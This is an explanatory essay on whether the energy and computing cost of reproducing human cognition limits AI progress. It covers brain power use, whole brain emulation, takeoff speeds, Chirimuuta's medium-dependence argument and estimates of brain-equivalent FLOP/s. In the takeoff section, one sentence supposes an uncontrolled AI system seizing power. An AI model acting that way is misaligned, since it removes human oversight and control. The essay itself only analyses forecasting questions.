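# Whether the cost of emulating human cognition in other media limits the speed of AI progress

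## What the question asks and how the argument runs

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. The largest data centres that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems can draw tens of millions of times as much. Some philosophers, engineers and forecasters infer from this gap that the cost of reproducing human thought in machines will slow AI progress, or at least rule out a sudden rise past human ability. Their opponents answer that AI need not copy the brain, that a trained system is nearly free to copy, and that computing keeps getting cheaper.

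The gap in power use between brains and computers depends on the machine. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, compared the brain's 20 W with the 80 W of the computer he was typing on. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts the brain at about 17 W and a large computing cluster at about 2 megawatts (MW, millions of watts), a ratio of some 120,000. (The paper says "up to six orders of magnitude", but its own figures give five.) NIST, the US standards institute, uses Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge that draws 20 MW, a million times the brain's 20 W. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the capacity of one of the biggest sites, Anthropic and Amazon's in New Carlisle, at about 1,037 MW as of November 2026. That is more than the city of San Diego draws on average, and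 as much as 52 million brains. Such sites also cost billions to build. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) estimates $6.4 billion for a much smaller one, Huawei's 170 MW site at Horinger.

These ratios alone don't show how much power an artificial mind would need. Epoch AI warns that its figures are for capacity, which a site may not use in full, and one site can run many jobs for many users at once. The comparison with Frontier also depends on a guess about how much computing a brain does. And training a new model is closer to educating a brain than to using one. Drawing a conclusion about AI progress from the brain's 20 watts takes several more steps, the first of which is to define "emulating human cognition."

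### What counts as emulating cognition

Emulating human cognition can mean copying one person's brain, complete with that person's memories. It can also mean building a machine that works the way human brains in general do, without being anyone in particular, or one that does whatever people can do with their minds, by any method. These goals differ greatly in what they require, and it is easy to estimate the requirements of one and then draw conclusions about another.

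Whole brain emulation is the project of copying a particular brain into a computer model that reproduces its internal causal workings as well as its outputs. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) drew up a roadmap for it in *Whole brain emulation*, and Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The 2025 report adopts the roadmap's distinction between "simulation" and "emulation", words that most people use interchangeably. A *simulation* matches the target system's outputs when given the same inputs and starting conditions, whether or not it works the same way inside. An *emulation* matches those outputs by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biophysical detail.

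Their example is a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions as long as the conversation stays close to what the diary covers. Outside that range it will probably fail, because a diary holds far less information than one would need to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and very different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely make up something plausible, whereas an emulation would retrieve the actual memory or report that there is none.

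The cost of an emulation depends heavily on the chosen level of detail. A model that tracks individual molecules costs far more to run than one that tracks only neurons and their connections. Zanichelli and colleagues treat how much detail a faithful emulation needs as an open empirical question. Glial cells (brain cells that are not neurons), hormones, neuropeptides and the rules by which connections change may all turn out to matter. They do propose a minimum standard, which they call a *minimal brain emulation*, with requirements on such things as the wiring diagram, the variety of cell types, the ability of connections to grow and vanish, and the time resolution. A model that meets this standard is only a candidate, and how closely it matches the real brain has to be measured separately.

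To build a machine that works like brains in general, its builders would not need to scan a particular person's brain, but they would still have to reproduce how brains work. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta uses the term "human-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for this sort of machine. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), she defines it as an AI that achieves the integrated human capacities, including consciousness and understanding, by approximating the brain's supposed algorithms in digital hardware.

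Forecasters usually set a lower bar than emulation. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how much computing power would be enough to do any cognitive task a human brain can do. Tom Davidson, in his *Takeoff speeds report*, defines AGI as a system, or a collection of systems, that can do virtually all the cognitive tasks that humans can. When a plumber fixes a leak, he counts looking, listening, picking a plan and deciding each hand movement as cognitive, and leaves out only the physical movement. A machine that met this standard need not be an emulation, or even a simulation in the sense above, because a simulation has to match the outputs of some target, and a program that proves theorems need not prove them the way any living mathematician would.

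### Which costs

"The cost" of an artificial mind also covers several things: developing it, copying it and running it. Developers pay for research, data and training once per model, before it does any useful work. Copying means putting a finished model onto another set of machines. Running it costs money for every hour it works, in electricity and in the use of chips and buildings.

A little algebra shows why it matters which of these someone has in mind. Let D be the cost of development and training, c the cost of making one copy, and r the cost of running one copy for an hour. If n copies each work for h hours, the average cost of an hour of work is

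D/(n × h) + c/h + r.

If a hypothetical model cost $1 billion to develop and each copy worked 10,000 hours, development would add $100,000 to the cost of each hour with a single copy, but only ten cents with a million copies. The first term doesn't shrink this way for humans, because nobody can copy a trained adult. A society that wants a million engineers has to raise and teach each of them. The brain's 20-watt power use counts only toward the energy cost in r.

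A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a format similar to scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Researchers measure training in FLOP because it takes a total amount of computation, while a running model needs a certain rate, measured in FLOP/s. A machine that performs 1e15 FLOP/s (1e15 is a 1 followed by fifteen zeros) performs about 8.6e19 FLOP in a day. Similarly, a watt measures the rate of energy use, while the energy used to train a model is a total. Popular comparisons sometimes divide one by the other, which is not a sensible way to compare them.

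FLOP/s is a narrow measure. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, which funded his work, Carlsmith points out that computers also need memory and enough bandwidth to move data in and out of it. Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so *brain-equivalent compute* is an estimate of the FLOP/s a machine would need to do what a human brain does. These estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* (2023) warns that assigning such a number to a nervous system is at least non-trivial and may be a mismeasurement.

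### What would be limited

The question is mostly about the speed of *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from partly useful to far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one lasts decades. Davidson's report distinguishes two kinds. *Capabilities takeoff* concerns how quickly AI systems, taken together, approach and pass human intelligence. *Impact takeoff* concerns how quickly AI's effect on the world goes from significant (he suggests about $5 trillion a year added to global output) to transformative, comparable to that of the industrial revolution.

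A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can happen without the other. Regulation and safety concerns might keep very capable systems out of the economy, and if those obstacles eased over decades, the effects would arrive slowly. Or rules might prevent almost all economic effects of AI until an uncontrolled system seized power, and then the effects would arrive suddenly.

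Impact and capabilities also need different measures. For impact, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. For capabilities, Davidson mostly uses the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020.

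### The cost argument

A *medium*, or substrate, is the physical material in which a process runs, such as living neurons or silicon chips. The reasoning that starts from the 20 watts, which can be called *the cost argument*, has four premises.

1. Brains produce human cognition cheaply.
2. Reproducing that cognition in another medium costs far more.
3. AI that would drive rapid progress must reproduce it.
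4. Nobody will quickly remove the extra cost, or quickly pay it.

The brain's energy use, which premise 1 describes as low, is low only compared with a computer's. The brain makes up 2% of body weight but accounts for 20% of the body's metabolic load, and Balasubramanian estimates that it uses ten times as much energy per gram as muscle. Jamadar and colleagues estimate that goal-directed thought uses only about 5% more energy than the brain uses at rest. In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI*, Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues (2026) argue that brains also learn and adapt over a lifetime on orders of magnitude less energy than AI systems use. The premise leaves out everything else that goes into raising a person, such as food for the rest of the body and years of other people's time.

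People hold premise 2 in milder and stronger forms. In a Texas A&M article (2025), a researcher named Suin called gigawatt data centres unsustainable "with current computing methods", which leaves open that better methods will come. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* goes further and argues that a machine well beyond human intelligence would need far more energy than civilisation has available, though it does not call such a machine impossible in principle. Chirimuuta argues that no fundamentally different material could reproduce the brain's abilities without drastic increases in cost. "Far more" might thus mean ten times or a billion times, and the difference matters for premise 4 because investors might pay a cost that is ten times too high.

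Premise 4 must also specify how long the extra cost will last. Denying that takeoff could happen within months requires the cost to last for years, and denying that AGI will arrive this century requires it to last the century. For that whole period, the premise must rule out both that cheaper chips or better algorithms will remove the cost and that anyone will pay it because they expect the machine to earn back more than it costs.

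The argument looks weakest in how premises 2 and 3 connect, because both depend on the word "reproduce". If it means reproducing how the brain works, then premise 3 means that only a machine that works like a brain could drive rapid progress, and no figure for energy use can establish that. If it means matching what people can do, premise 3 is easy to grant, at least for research, since an AI cannot take over the work of researchers without being able to do it. But premise 2 is then about the resources needed by whatever method turns out to work, which may have little to do with the resources needed to imitate neurons. The argument fails if "reproduce" refers to the brain's workings in premise 2 and to human performance in premise 3. Chirimuuta's conclusion covers only AI that approximates the brain's own algorithms, and she leaves room for an "alien" kind of intelligence in artificial networks,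 so anyone who wants to use her paper against rapid takeoff has to get premise 3 from another source.

### Three conclusions it might support

Even if all four premises hold, "costs limit AI progress" could still mean that AGI arrives later, that AI improves more slowly after that, or that the world can run fewer copies of AGI.

High development and training costs are the most direct reason AGI would arrive later. If the first AGI needs a training run that nobody can afford for thirty years, it won't arrive before then. But a late arrival is little reason to expect a slow takeoff. Davidson even finds that, for a given AGI training requirement, a faster takeoff goes with a later AGI, because the weaker systems before it did less to speed up the work.

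The costs can slow progress after AGI arrives only if they recur. Developers pay once to train each model, then pay again for the next model and the experiments that lead to it. If each step past human level takes more scarce computing power than the last, capabilities might rise over decades even if AGI arrives early.

The computing power needed to run an AGI limits how many copies the world can run at once. That number is the FLOP/s available for running AGIs divided by the FLOP/s each copy needs. Davidson separates this from the question of what AI can do. An AI might be able to perform half of all cognitive tasks, but if there is only enough computing power to run one copy, it replaces hardly anyone. He likes to use 10 billion running AGIs as the point at which the collective abilities of AIs clearly exceed those of humanity. If each copy needed a thousand times the computing power a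 forecaster had assumed, the chips expected to run 10 billion AGIs would run 10 million.

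## Whether thinking depends on living tissue

Chirimuuta claims that no fundamentally different material could reproduce the brain's abilities without drastic increases in cost, which is the strong form of premise 2. The claim comes from an older philosophical dispute over whether thinking depends on the material that does it. Most of that dispute was about what is possible in principle, with no limit on time, money or energy. Chirimuuta asks what people could actually build, which matters more for the speed of AI progress.

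### Medium independence

The philosopher John Haugeland brought the term *medium independence* into the philosophy of computing in 1985 to describe formal systems, which consist of tokens and rules for manipulating them. Williams (2025), in *Two senses of medium independence*, retells his example of two people playing chess from opposite penthouses, with 32 radio-controlled helicopters as pieces and 64 rooftops as squares. This would be a real game of chess, because the rules don't depend on the weight or shape of the pieces. In billiards, by contrast, changing the size or texture of the balls changes the game. Haugeland thought that minds might be like chess, with brain cells and electronic circuits as two media for equivalent systems.

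Gualtiero Piccinini, a philosopher who works on what makes a physical system a computer, arrives at the term from the other direction, starting with a physical mechanism and leaving out details of its material until only what matters to the computation remains. On his account, a system computes when it follows rules that refer only to differences between the states of its parts, not to what the parts are made of. Trapping a mouse is not computation because, although a mousetrap can be built in many ways, every design has to hold a mouse, so its parts need physical properties such as rigidity. Digestion is even further from computation, because a description of it has to name particular molecules and the reactions between them.

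Piccinini holds that brains compute. Neurons signal with *spikes*, which are brief electrical pulses, and he argues that the rate and timing of the spikes are what matter to the computation. A silicon circuit could produce the same rates and timings. *The Medium-Independence of Computation, Neural Computing, and Neurotransmitters*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that nobody knows whether rate and timing are all that matters, because neurons also signal with chemicals called neurotransmitters. If some of these carry part of the computation, then either some computations depend on their medium, or existing theories of computation do not fit the brain, or some of the brain's thinking is not computation. The abstract correctly notes that nobody has shown that neurotransmitters cannot play this role, but that is not evidence that they do.

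The philosopher Zoe Drayson thinks critics who point to the brain's chemistry have misunderstood the claim. As Chirimuuta reports her argument, everyone agrees that the physical properties of neural tissue affect how it processes information. But computing means implementing a formal system, and formal systems do not depend on any physical property. If the brain computes, its computations are as medium independent as a laptop's. Piccinini has answered Chirimuuta's earlier criticisms along similar lines.

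Chirimuuta doubts that brains implement formal systems. Neuroscientists build computational models of the brain by leaving things out, and such a model does not show that the brain runs the mathematics in it. More usefully, she also grants Drayson's point for the sake of argument and asks whether anyone could build the alternative. The mechanical computers that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century could in principle run Microsoft Word, but nobody could make one big and fast enough. If running the brain's formal system in silicon took "a data centre the size of Asia", its medium independence would be of no use to an engineer.

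Drayson and Piccinini may therefore be right about computation without weakening premise 2, which is about cost. Chirimuuta credits Paul Thagard with making a similar point in 2022. Thagard argued that even if human thought is a kind of computation, running it in other materials might take too much energy to be feasible.

### The two conditions

Chirimuuta says that a system's functioning has *practical medium independence* if a formal description of the system meets two conditions. People could feasibly implement the description in a fundamentally different material, and it is rich enough to account for everything that observers have found the system able to do. If no description meets both conditions, the system is *practically medium dependent*.

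She uses "fundamentally different" to mean as different as inorganic chemistry, carbon-based organic chemistry and the biochemistry of living cells are from one another. She uses "feasible" to mean that the laws of nature allow it and that it would fit within a reasonable estimate of the resources available to humans, without assuming unrealistic new technologies.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. Artificial neural networks that model areas of the brain run on ordinary computers, but they reproduce only some of what those areas do. A model that included every molecular signal might reproduce all of it, but would take too many resources to run. In her view, today's digital computers meet both conditions, since engineers could probably build machines from quite different chemical components that did the same jobs, though less efficiently.

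The demand for completeness is strict. Caffeine, for example, makes people more alert by blocking the brain's receptors for a molecule called adenosine. A machine that could do every human job but had nothing that worked like adenosine would arguably fail to meet the demand, because it would lack an observed feature of human attention. That strictness makes sense for judging whether a machine is equivalent to a brain, but it would hardly matter to an employer deciding whether to use the machine.

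### The resource argument

Chirimuuta's reason for thinking that the brain is practically medium dependent runs in four steps.

1. Signalling costs energy, and animals have little energy to spare.
2. A system that is indifferent to its material leaves most of that material's capacity for signalling unused, and has to spend resources protecting its code from physical disturbance.
3. Evolution will therefore have produced brains that signal by means of the particular physics and chemistry of their own cells.
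4. So no description of the brain is both complete enough to capture what it can do and simple enough to run on digital hardware at a feasible cost.

The argument's first step, about energy, is hard to dispute. Neurons take a lot of energy to build and maintain, and larger nervous systems help animals survive, so natural selection favoured brains that sent more information for less energy. Chirimuuta cites Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, who argue that most signalling in the brain consists of local chemical reactions that use little energy. Neurons use spikes, which take more energy, when a signal has to travel far or arrive at a precise time. She claims only that brains could not have evolved to waste enormous amounts of energy, not that they are as efficient as physics allows.

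Chirimuuta imagines using a person's forearm to send signals, to show what a system loses by ignoring its material. A digital code with only two positions gets one bit from each arm. An analogue code, in which any angle can count as a signal, gets many more, limited only by how well an observer can tell one angle from another. The analogue code gains this capacity by using the way an arm moves, which would also make it harder to transfer to a candle or a flag.

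An arm carries log₂ N bits if the observer can distinguish N of its angles. Sixteen angles give four bits, and each further bit requires twice as many angles. To send 20 bits with one arm, the signaller would have to choose among about a million angles, and a tiny tremor would garble the message. Twenty arms that each point either up or down could send the same message with very little precision.

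Sarpeshkar's *Analog Versus Digital* (1998) compared analogue and digital computation in electronics. Chirimuuta cites him for the finding that analogue computation can in principle use far less energy and far fewer components, while digital computation copes much better with noise. According to the National Academies' *Frontiers of Engineering* (2012), which draws on his work, analogue uses less energy at low precision and digital uses less at high precision. Sarpeshkar concluded that the most efficient design mixes the two and spreads the computation over many wires, and that the brain probably works this way.

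His results support Chirimuuta's claim that brains save energy by using the physics of their parts, but they do not show that using more of a material's properties always saves energy. At high precision, restricting a component to a few clearly separated states saves energy overall. Spikes, which are all-or-nothing, look like a restriction of this kind that evolved even though imposing it takes energy.

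We also can't conclude much about living cells in particular from the comparison. Chirimuuta grants that analogue machines can be practically medium independent too, since a mechanical calculating device would do the same job with a plastic disc instead of a metal one. If a system saves energy by exploiting the physics of its material, engineers can try to do the same with silicon. This is one aim of *neuromorphic computing*, the design of hardware that borrows features of nervous systems. Chirimuuta expects it to yield more efficient computers, though not human-like AGI. Such computers would reduce some of the extra cost in premise 2 without using living neurons.

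Chirimuuta (2024), in *The case against medium independence*, illustrates the cost of protecting a code by imagining someone who uses the positions of sheep on a hillside to send messages. The sender could put up electric fences that keep the sheep on fixed paths. The code would then work equally well with goats, but somebody has to build the fences and pay for the electricity. Or the sender could slowly develop a code that fits how the sheep move when left to wander. That is much cheaper, but the code depends on the terrain, the weather and how hungry the sheep are, so it would not work with goats. In a computer, the fences correspond to whatever keeps voltages within the ranges that stand for 0 and 1, including the fans that stop the chips from overheating.

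She does not estimate how much of a computer's energy goes to such protection. Brains need protection too. Chirimuuta notes that they have to prevent electrical cross-talk and unwanted chemical reactions, and mammals also use a great deal of energy to keep their temperature steady. Nobody has shown that differences in the energy used for protection explain much of the gap in energy use between a brain and a data centre.

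Chirimuuta draws on Michael Conrad's 1989 comparison of brains and digital computers. A programmable machine has to keep its functions separate from the details of its hardware so that people can change its program without rebuilding it. The brain has no such separation, because it changes its own structure as it learns. Conrad thought a programmable system could replace the brain only if this malleability were "completely irrelevant to adaptive behavior", which he considered unreasonable to expect.

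His conclusion is too strong. Artificial neural networks also change as they learn, although the changes are to stored numbers rather than to the chips. A computer can therefore represent a system that alters its own structure, but it is unclear how much biological detail the representation needs. Keeping what a network has learned separate from the hardware also makes it cheap to copy. In terms of the cost formula in the previous section, a digital system may have a higher running cost, r, in return for a very low copying cost, c, so it can use more energy than a biological system and still have a lower total cost.

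### Whether the brain's fine detail matters

The third step is partly a prediction about biology, and there is a good deal of evidence that chemistry matters to how brains work. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that the brain's metabolism and its information processing are too intertwined to separate. One example is ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, which neurons and some glial cells also use as a signal. Another is the astrocyte, a type of glial cell that helps to regulate the connections between neurons. A model that contains only spikes leaves out both ATP signalling and astrocytes, and Cao cites experiments in which astrocytes directly controlled behaviour in fruit flies, including their startle response.

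Chirimuuta adds that even spikes have chemical effects, since they typically cause the neuron to release neurotransmitters. Each neuron also has a set of chemical sensors, and she sees no efficient way to reproduce their interactions without the original chemicals.

Even if a brain can't work without a particular molecule, a model of what the brain does may not need the molecule's details. A neurotransmitter fits its receptor because of its shape, but if its effect on the receiving cell is always a rise in voltage of a certain size, a model can replace the molecule with a number. If the effect also depends on a dozen other chemicals and on what the cell did an hour ago, the model needs more numbers, but perhaps still far fewer than it would need to track every atom. The resource argument gives a reason to expect the effects to be complicated. It doesn't show how complicated they are, or which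 of them a person uses to write a proof and which only keep the cell alive.

There is also reason to expect that much of the detail does not matter at any given moment, since brains keep working while cells die and molecules are constantly replaced by others of the same kind. In a 2018 review that Cao quotes, Chirimuuta herself wrote that biological systems keep functioning despite constant disturbances, and compared the patterns that matter to the spiral of a tornado, which stays the same while the air in it changes. She argued that scientists need descriptions at an intermediate level to see such patterns. Cao doubts that there are likely to be intermediate descriptions that apply to quite different materials. If there are, researchers could look among them for a model that is complete enough and still practical to run.

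Simulations of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, provide some evidence on this. In 2018, Anton Arkhipov and colleagues published a model of a circuit in the visual cortex. Chirimuuta acknowledges that they reported "surprisingly good performance" from an extremely simplified version compared with a more detailed one. The same evolutionary pressure for efficiency shaped that circuit, and a much simpler model still did well, so a circuit's efficiency is a poor guide to how much detail a model of it needs. The result covers only one circuit and a limited range of behaviour, so it does not show that a whole brain could be simplified as far. Chirimuuta treats how far one can simplify as an open question in neuroscience, and offers her argument as a reason to expect that the answer will be "not very far".

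### What the cost would be

Even if the fine detail matters, the fourth step still requires that a sufficiently detailed model would take too much computation to run. Cao points out that simulating the interaction of just two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. A simulation many orders of magnitude less efficient than the original may be impossible to complete in the time and space available, even if the theory of computation allows it. Chirimuuta relies on this point when she argues that molecular simulations cannot be scaled up to a neural circuit, let alone a whole brain.

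This argument is persuasive about simulations that follow molecules as they move, but less so about models whose detail falls between those and the simplest neural networks. A modeller can use a few equations to represent a chemical by its concentration and average effect, and add detail only where the simpler version fails. Ruling this out would require showing that every such shortcut loses some capacity that matters. Chirimuuta allows that medium dependence comes in degrees, and the argument shows only that the brain has some of it.

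Chirimuuta also argues from the energy use of existing AI. Networks with as many units as the brain has neurons, each far simpler than a neuron, already use more energy than anyone but the richest technology companies can afford. She infers that adding biological detail would make them impossible to run, but she does not say how much the detail would multiply their energy use, which is necessary to support the inference. She says researchers could still estimate how much computation it would take to simulate the chemical and electrical signalling of a single circuit. Such an estimate would help show whether the obstacle is the energy available with current technology or a need for resources on a cosmic scale.

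That difference matters greatly for AI forecasts. Suppose the price of computation halved every two years. A model that cost a thousand times too much would become affordable in about 20 years, after ten halvings. One that cost 1e15 times too much would take about a century, if prices could keep falling for that long. The resource argument is compatible with both cases. In the first, premise 2 is true and premise 4 implies only a modest delay. In the second, human-like AGI on digital hardware would be out of reach for any purpose relevant to forecasting takeoff.

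### Whether AI progress needs human-like cognition

Even a very high cost estimate would apply only to human-like AGI. Chirimuuta denies that artificial networks copy human intelligence, but not that they may have an "alien" intelligence. The argument therefore still depends on premise 3, that the AI that would drive rapid progress must reproduce human cognition.

Cao's doubts apply mainly to the full collection of mental states that an organism has in ordinary life. She is agnostic or even optimistic about other systems having very specific abilities, tested under restrictive conditions, because fewer of the brain's properties matter for these. She cites artificial networks as relatively successful examples.

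Cao also distinguishes an output from the process that produced it. Some philosophers argue that problem solving cannot depend on the medium because "an answer is an answer", whether a person speaks it or a screen displays it. Cao replies that a chess move is the same however the player communicates it, but it does not follow that two players found it in the same way. That is a good reply to someone who thinks that a chess program must have a mind like a grandmaster's. For premise 3, though, the output is usually what matters. If an AI system designs a better chip, the chip is just as fast whether or not the system understood its work as an engineer would. Chess programs already beat every human player, and language models write working software, though neither has neurotransmitters.

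In some work, people pay for the process. A patient may want a therapist who has felt grief, and a machine's advice, however good, would not fully substitute for that. If Chirimuuta is right, such jobs might stay with humans for a long time. That could slow the economic effects of AI, but it would barely slow AI research, where colleagues can test a result regardless of what its discoverer experienced.

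A better defence of premise 3 is that only a human-like system could produce good enough outputs across a wide enough range of work. Researchers have to notice when an experiment has gone wrong in an unforeseen way and learn from a handful of examples. Chirimuuta notes that artificial networks learn at very different rates from animals and attributes this to the chemical processes the networks leave out. She also cites work finding that claims of equivalence between networks and brains fail under close examination. Success at narrow tasks is therefore weak evidence that the same methods will work for everything a scientist does.

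But a system that learns differently may still be able to do the work. Developers can make up for slow learning with more data and computation, so the weakness may raise the price of an AI researcher without making one impossible. A single system also does not have to do everything, since a collection of systems can meet Davidson's definition of AGI. A defense of premise 3 would have to identify an ability that research requires, that depends on how the brain works, and that no other method can supply at an affordable price. Neither Chirimuuta nor Cao identifies one, so the premise is a conjecture.

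People who reject the premise often compare AI with aircraft. An airliner flies faster than any bird and carries hundreds of passengers, without feathers or flapping wings. Someone in 1900 who had worked out the cost of building an artificial swallow, muscle by muscle, would have learned almost nothing about the future cost of air travel. The comparison does not require engineers to match everything a bird does. No airliner can perch on a twig, feed itself on insects or heal a broken wing. Bird flight, with all its abilities, may well be practically medium dependent in Chirimuuta's sense, but that did not hold back aviation, because passengers needed only transport.

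The comparison with flight is weaker as evidence that AI will succeed by other means. To fly, a machine needs enough lift to hold up its weight and enough thrust to overcome drag. Engineers could measure these separately and ignore feathers because they knew what wings were for. There is no agreed list of requirements for thinking. Researchers who leave the brain's chemistry out of a model may be omitting something incidental, like feathers, or something essential, like lift, and they will have to build the system and test it to find out. General intelligence also consists of many abilities, and a machine can have many of them but still lack one that matters.

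We also can't infer from the existence of aircraft how expensive a different method will be. Airliners burn a lot of fuel, and airlines buy it because they can sell the tickets. An intelligence that works nothing like a brain could likewise need far more power than a brain, or it could be cheap for the work it does. Finding out which requires looking at how much computation particular machines need and what supplying it costs.

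## What it costs to run as much computation as a brain

At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the 20 watts a brain uses would cost a fifth of a cent an hour. The cost of a computer that does as much computation depends on how much a brain does, and published estimates range from about 1e12 to 1e43 FLOP/s. At 2023 prices, the low end would cost a quarter of a cent an hour, and the high end would cost many times the output of the world economy. A few assumptions about neurons account for most of the range.

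### Counting synapses

Most estimates start from synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A spike that reaches a synapse makes the receiving neuron slightly more or less likely to fire. The estimator counts these events and decides how many FLOP to assign to each.

Carlsmith puts the number of neurons at about 100 billion, with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each. Taking the higher synapse count, one spike a second at each synapse and one FLOP per spike gives

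1e11 neurons × 1e4 synapses × 1 spike per second × 1 FLOP = 1e15 FLOP/s.

One spike a second is a plausible average because spikes take energy, even though some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second per neuron would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and that the average in the cortex is about 0.16. Carlsmith settles on an average of 0.1 to 1, whereas several older estimates used 100.

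The single FLOP stands for an addition. Each synapse has a strength, or weight, and an arriving spike shifts the receiving neuron's voltage by roughly that amount. The addition need not be very precise, because synapses seem to have few distinguishable strengths. One study that Carlsmith cites found at least 4.7 bits of information per synapse, and he guesses that eight-bit numbers would be enough. Real synapses are more complicated, since a spike sometimes fails to release any neurotransmitter, and the change in voltage builds up and fades over some milliseconds. Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for that rise and fall, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike to cover such complications. Low and high values for each factor give a total between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP/s.

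A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. It may need to do this hundreds or thousands of times a second, whether or not the neuron fires, so the total computation can be large even though there are far fewer neurons than synapses. The simplest option is a unit common in artificial neural networks that takes one operation per update. At 100 updates a second, 100 billion of these units need 1e13 FLOP/s. A model by Eugene Izhikevich, which reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons, takes 13 FLOP per neuron per millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, need about 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider these equations more detailed than necessary.

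Carlsmith allots a similar amount of computation to learning and adds almost nothing for glial cells and the brain's slower chemical signals. Many of these signals act slowly or on whole groups of cells at once, and by one estimate a non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron. Cao and Chirimuuta would probably object. Carlsmith concedes that he is deferring to neuroscientists who treat such signals as secondary, and that they may do so because of outdated assumptions or the limits of their instruments. Even if the signals are central, modeling them may take little computation, because a model can need to update a hormone's level only once a second even when the hormone changes everything a circuit does.

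### Retinas, heat and communication

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec based an estimate for the whole brain on a part of its work that computers could already do. He estimated that a computer could do what the retina does with about 1e9 calculations a second, and multiplied by 100,000 to get 1e14 for the brain. A similar calculation by Ralph Merkle gave 1e12 to 1e14. This method compares outputs, so it doesn't require knowing which molecules matter. But the retina may be a poor sample of the brain, and the programs used for comparison may not do everything a retina does. Carlsmith notes that some recent neural-network models of retinal cells imply higher numbers, though he gives them little weight.

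Physics offers a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, that is

1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules.

A brain that uses 20 joules a second can therefore erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gets 1.6e22 because he uses 1.3e-21 joules per bit, less than half of what the formula gives. Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than this kind of limit, though he doesn't consider the method conclusive. It assumes, for example, that a computer can imitate each of the brain's bit erasures with about one FLOP.

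A fourth approach looks at communication. Traversed edges per second, or TEPS, measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network. The research group AI Impacts estimated that the brain performs at between 1.8e13 and 6.4e14 TEPS. Some existing computers scored about 1.7 billion TEPS for every 1e12 FLOP/s. If brains had the same ratio, that range would correspond to about 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s. This estimate is not fully independent of the first method, because the TEPS range equals AI Impacts' synapse count (1.8e14 to 3.2e14) multiplied by its firing rate (0.1 to 2 spikes a second). Anything important that the synapse count leaves out would therefore be missing from this estimate too.

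### Why the estimates disagree

The widest range comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which estimates the computation needed at many levels of detail. As Carlsmith reports their figures, a model that tracks only the average activity of groups of neurons needs 1e15 FLOP/s, and a network of individual spiking neurons needs 1e18. Adding the concentrations of the chemicals in each part of a neuron takes 1e25, and following single molecules takes 1e43. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, most participants expected the right level to lie between 1e18 and 1e25. This range is unsurprisingly higher than Carlsmith's own estimates, because the participants were considering what it would take to copy a brain, while he considers only what it would take to perform the same tasks.

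That explanation doesn't cover Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Like Carlsmith, they want to know how much computation machines need to do human work, but they put the brain at 1e20 to 1e21 FLOP/s. They start from the synapse count of 1e15, then add about three orders of magnitude because real neurons are far more complex than the units of artificial networks, and about two more because a neuron computes all the time, not only when it fires. They compare counting only the spikes to estimating the size of a file by counting the 1s.

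The second correction is partly a misreading of Carlsmith. He does count spikes at synapses, but his budget for firing already includes recalculating every neuron between 100 and 10,000 times a second, and that budget is at most 1e17 for all the models described above. So the disagreement is mostly about how complex a neuron is.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders rely on work by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the human brain. The network needed about 1e7 FLOP to imitate each millisecond of the neuron's activity. Running one such network for each of 100 billion neurons would take 1e21 FLOP/s. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders add that evolution would be unlikely to have kept the hundreds of proteins in a synapse if a single number could do the same job.

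The experiment shows that a neuron's response to its inputs can be complicated, but not that a smaller network would have failed or that a brain needs all of the behaviour the network learned to copy. Some of the proteins may only keep a synapse's strength stable, which a cell has to work to do but a computer can do without any arithmetic. There is also some direct evidence that circuits tolerate simplification. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of a crustacean nerve circuit, and very different settings produced much the same activity. However, Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that the biological details help it move smoothly between modes of operation, which most computational models cannot reproduce.

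Carlsmith concludes that 1e15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 1e21 is needed. He warns that his choice of experts may have biased his estimates downward. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are less committed to 1e20 than they may appear, since they give an 80% chance that AGI will need an amount of computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, a range that extends down to 1e16.

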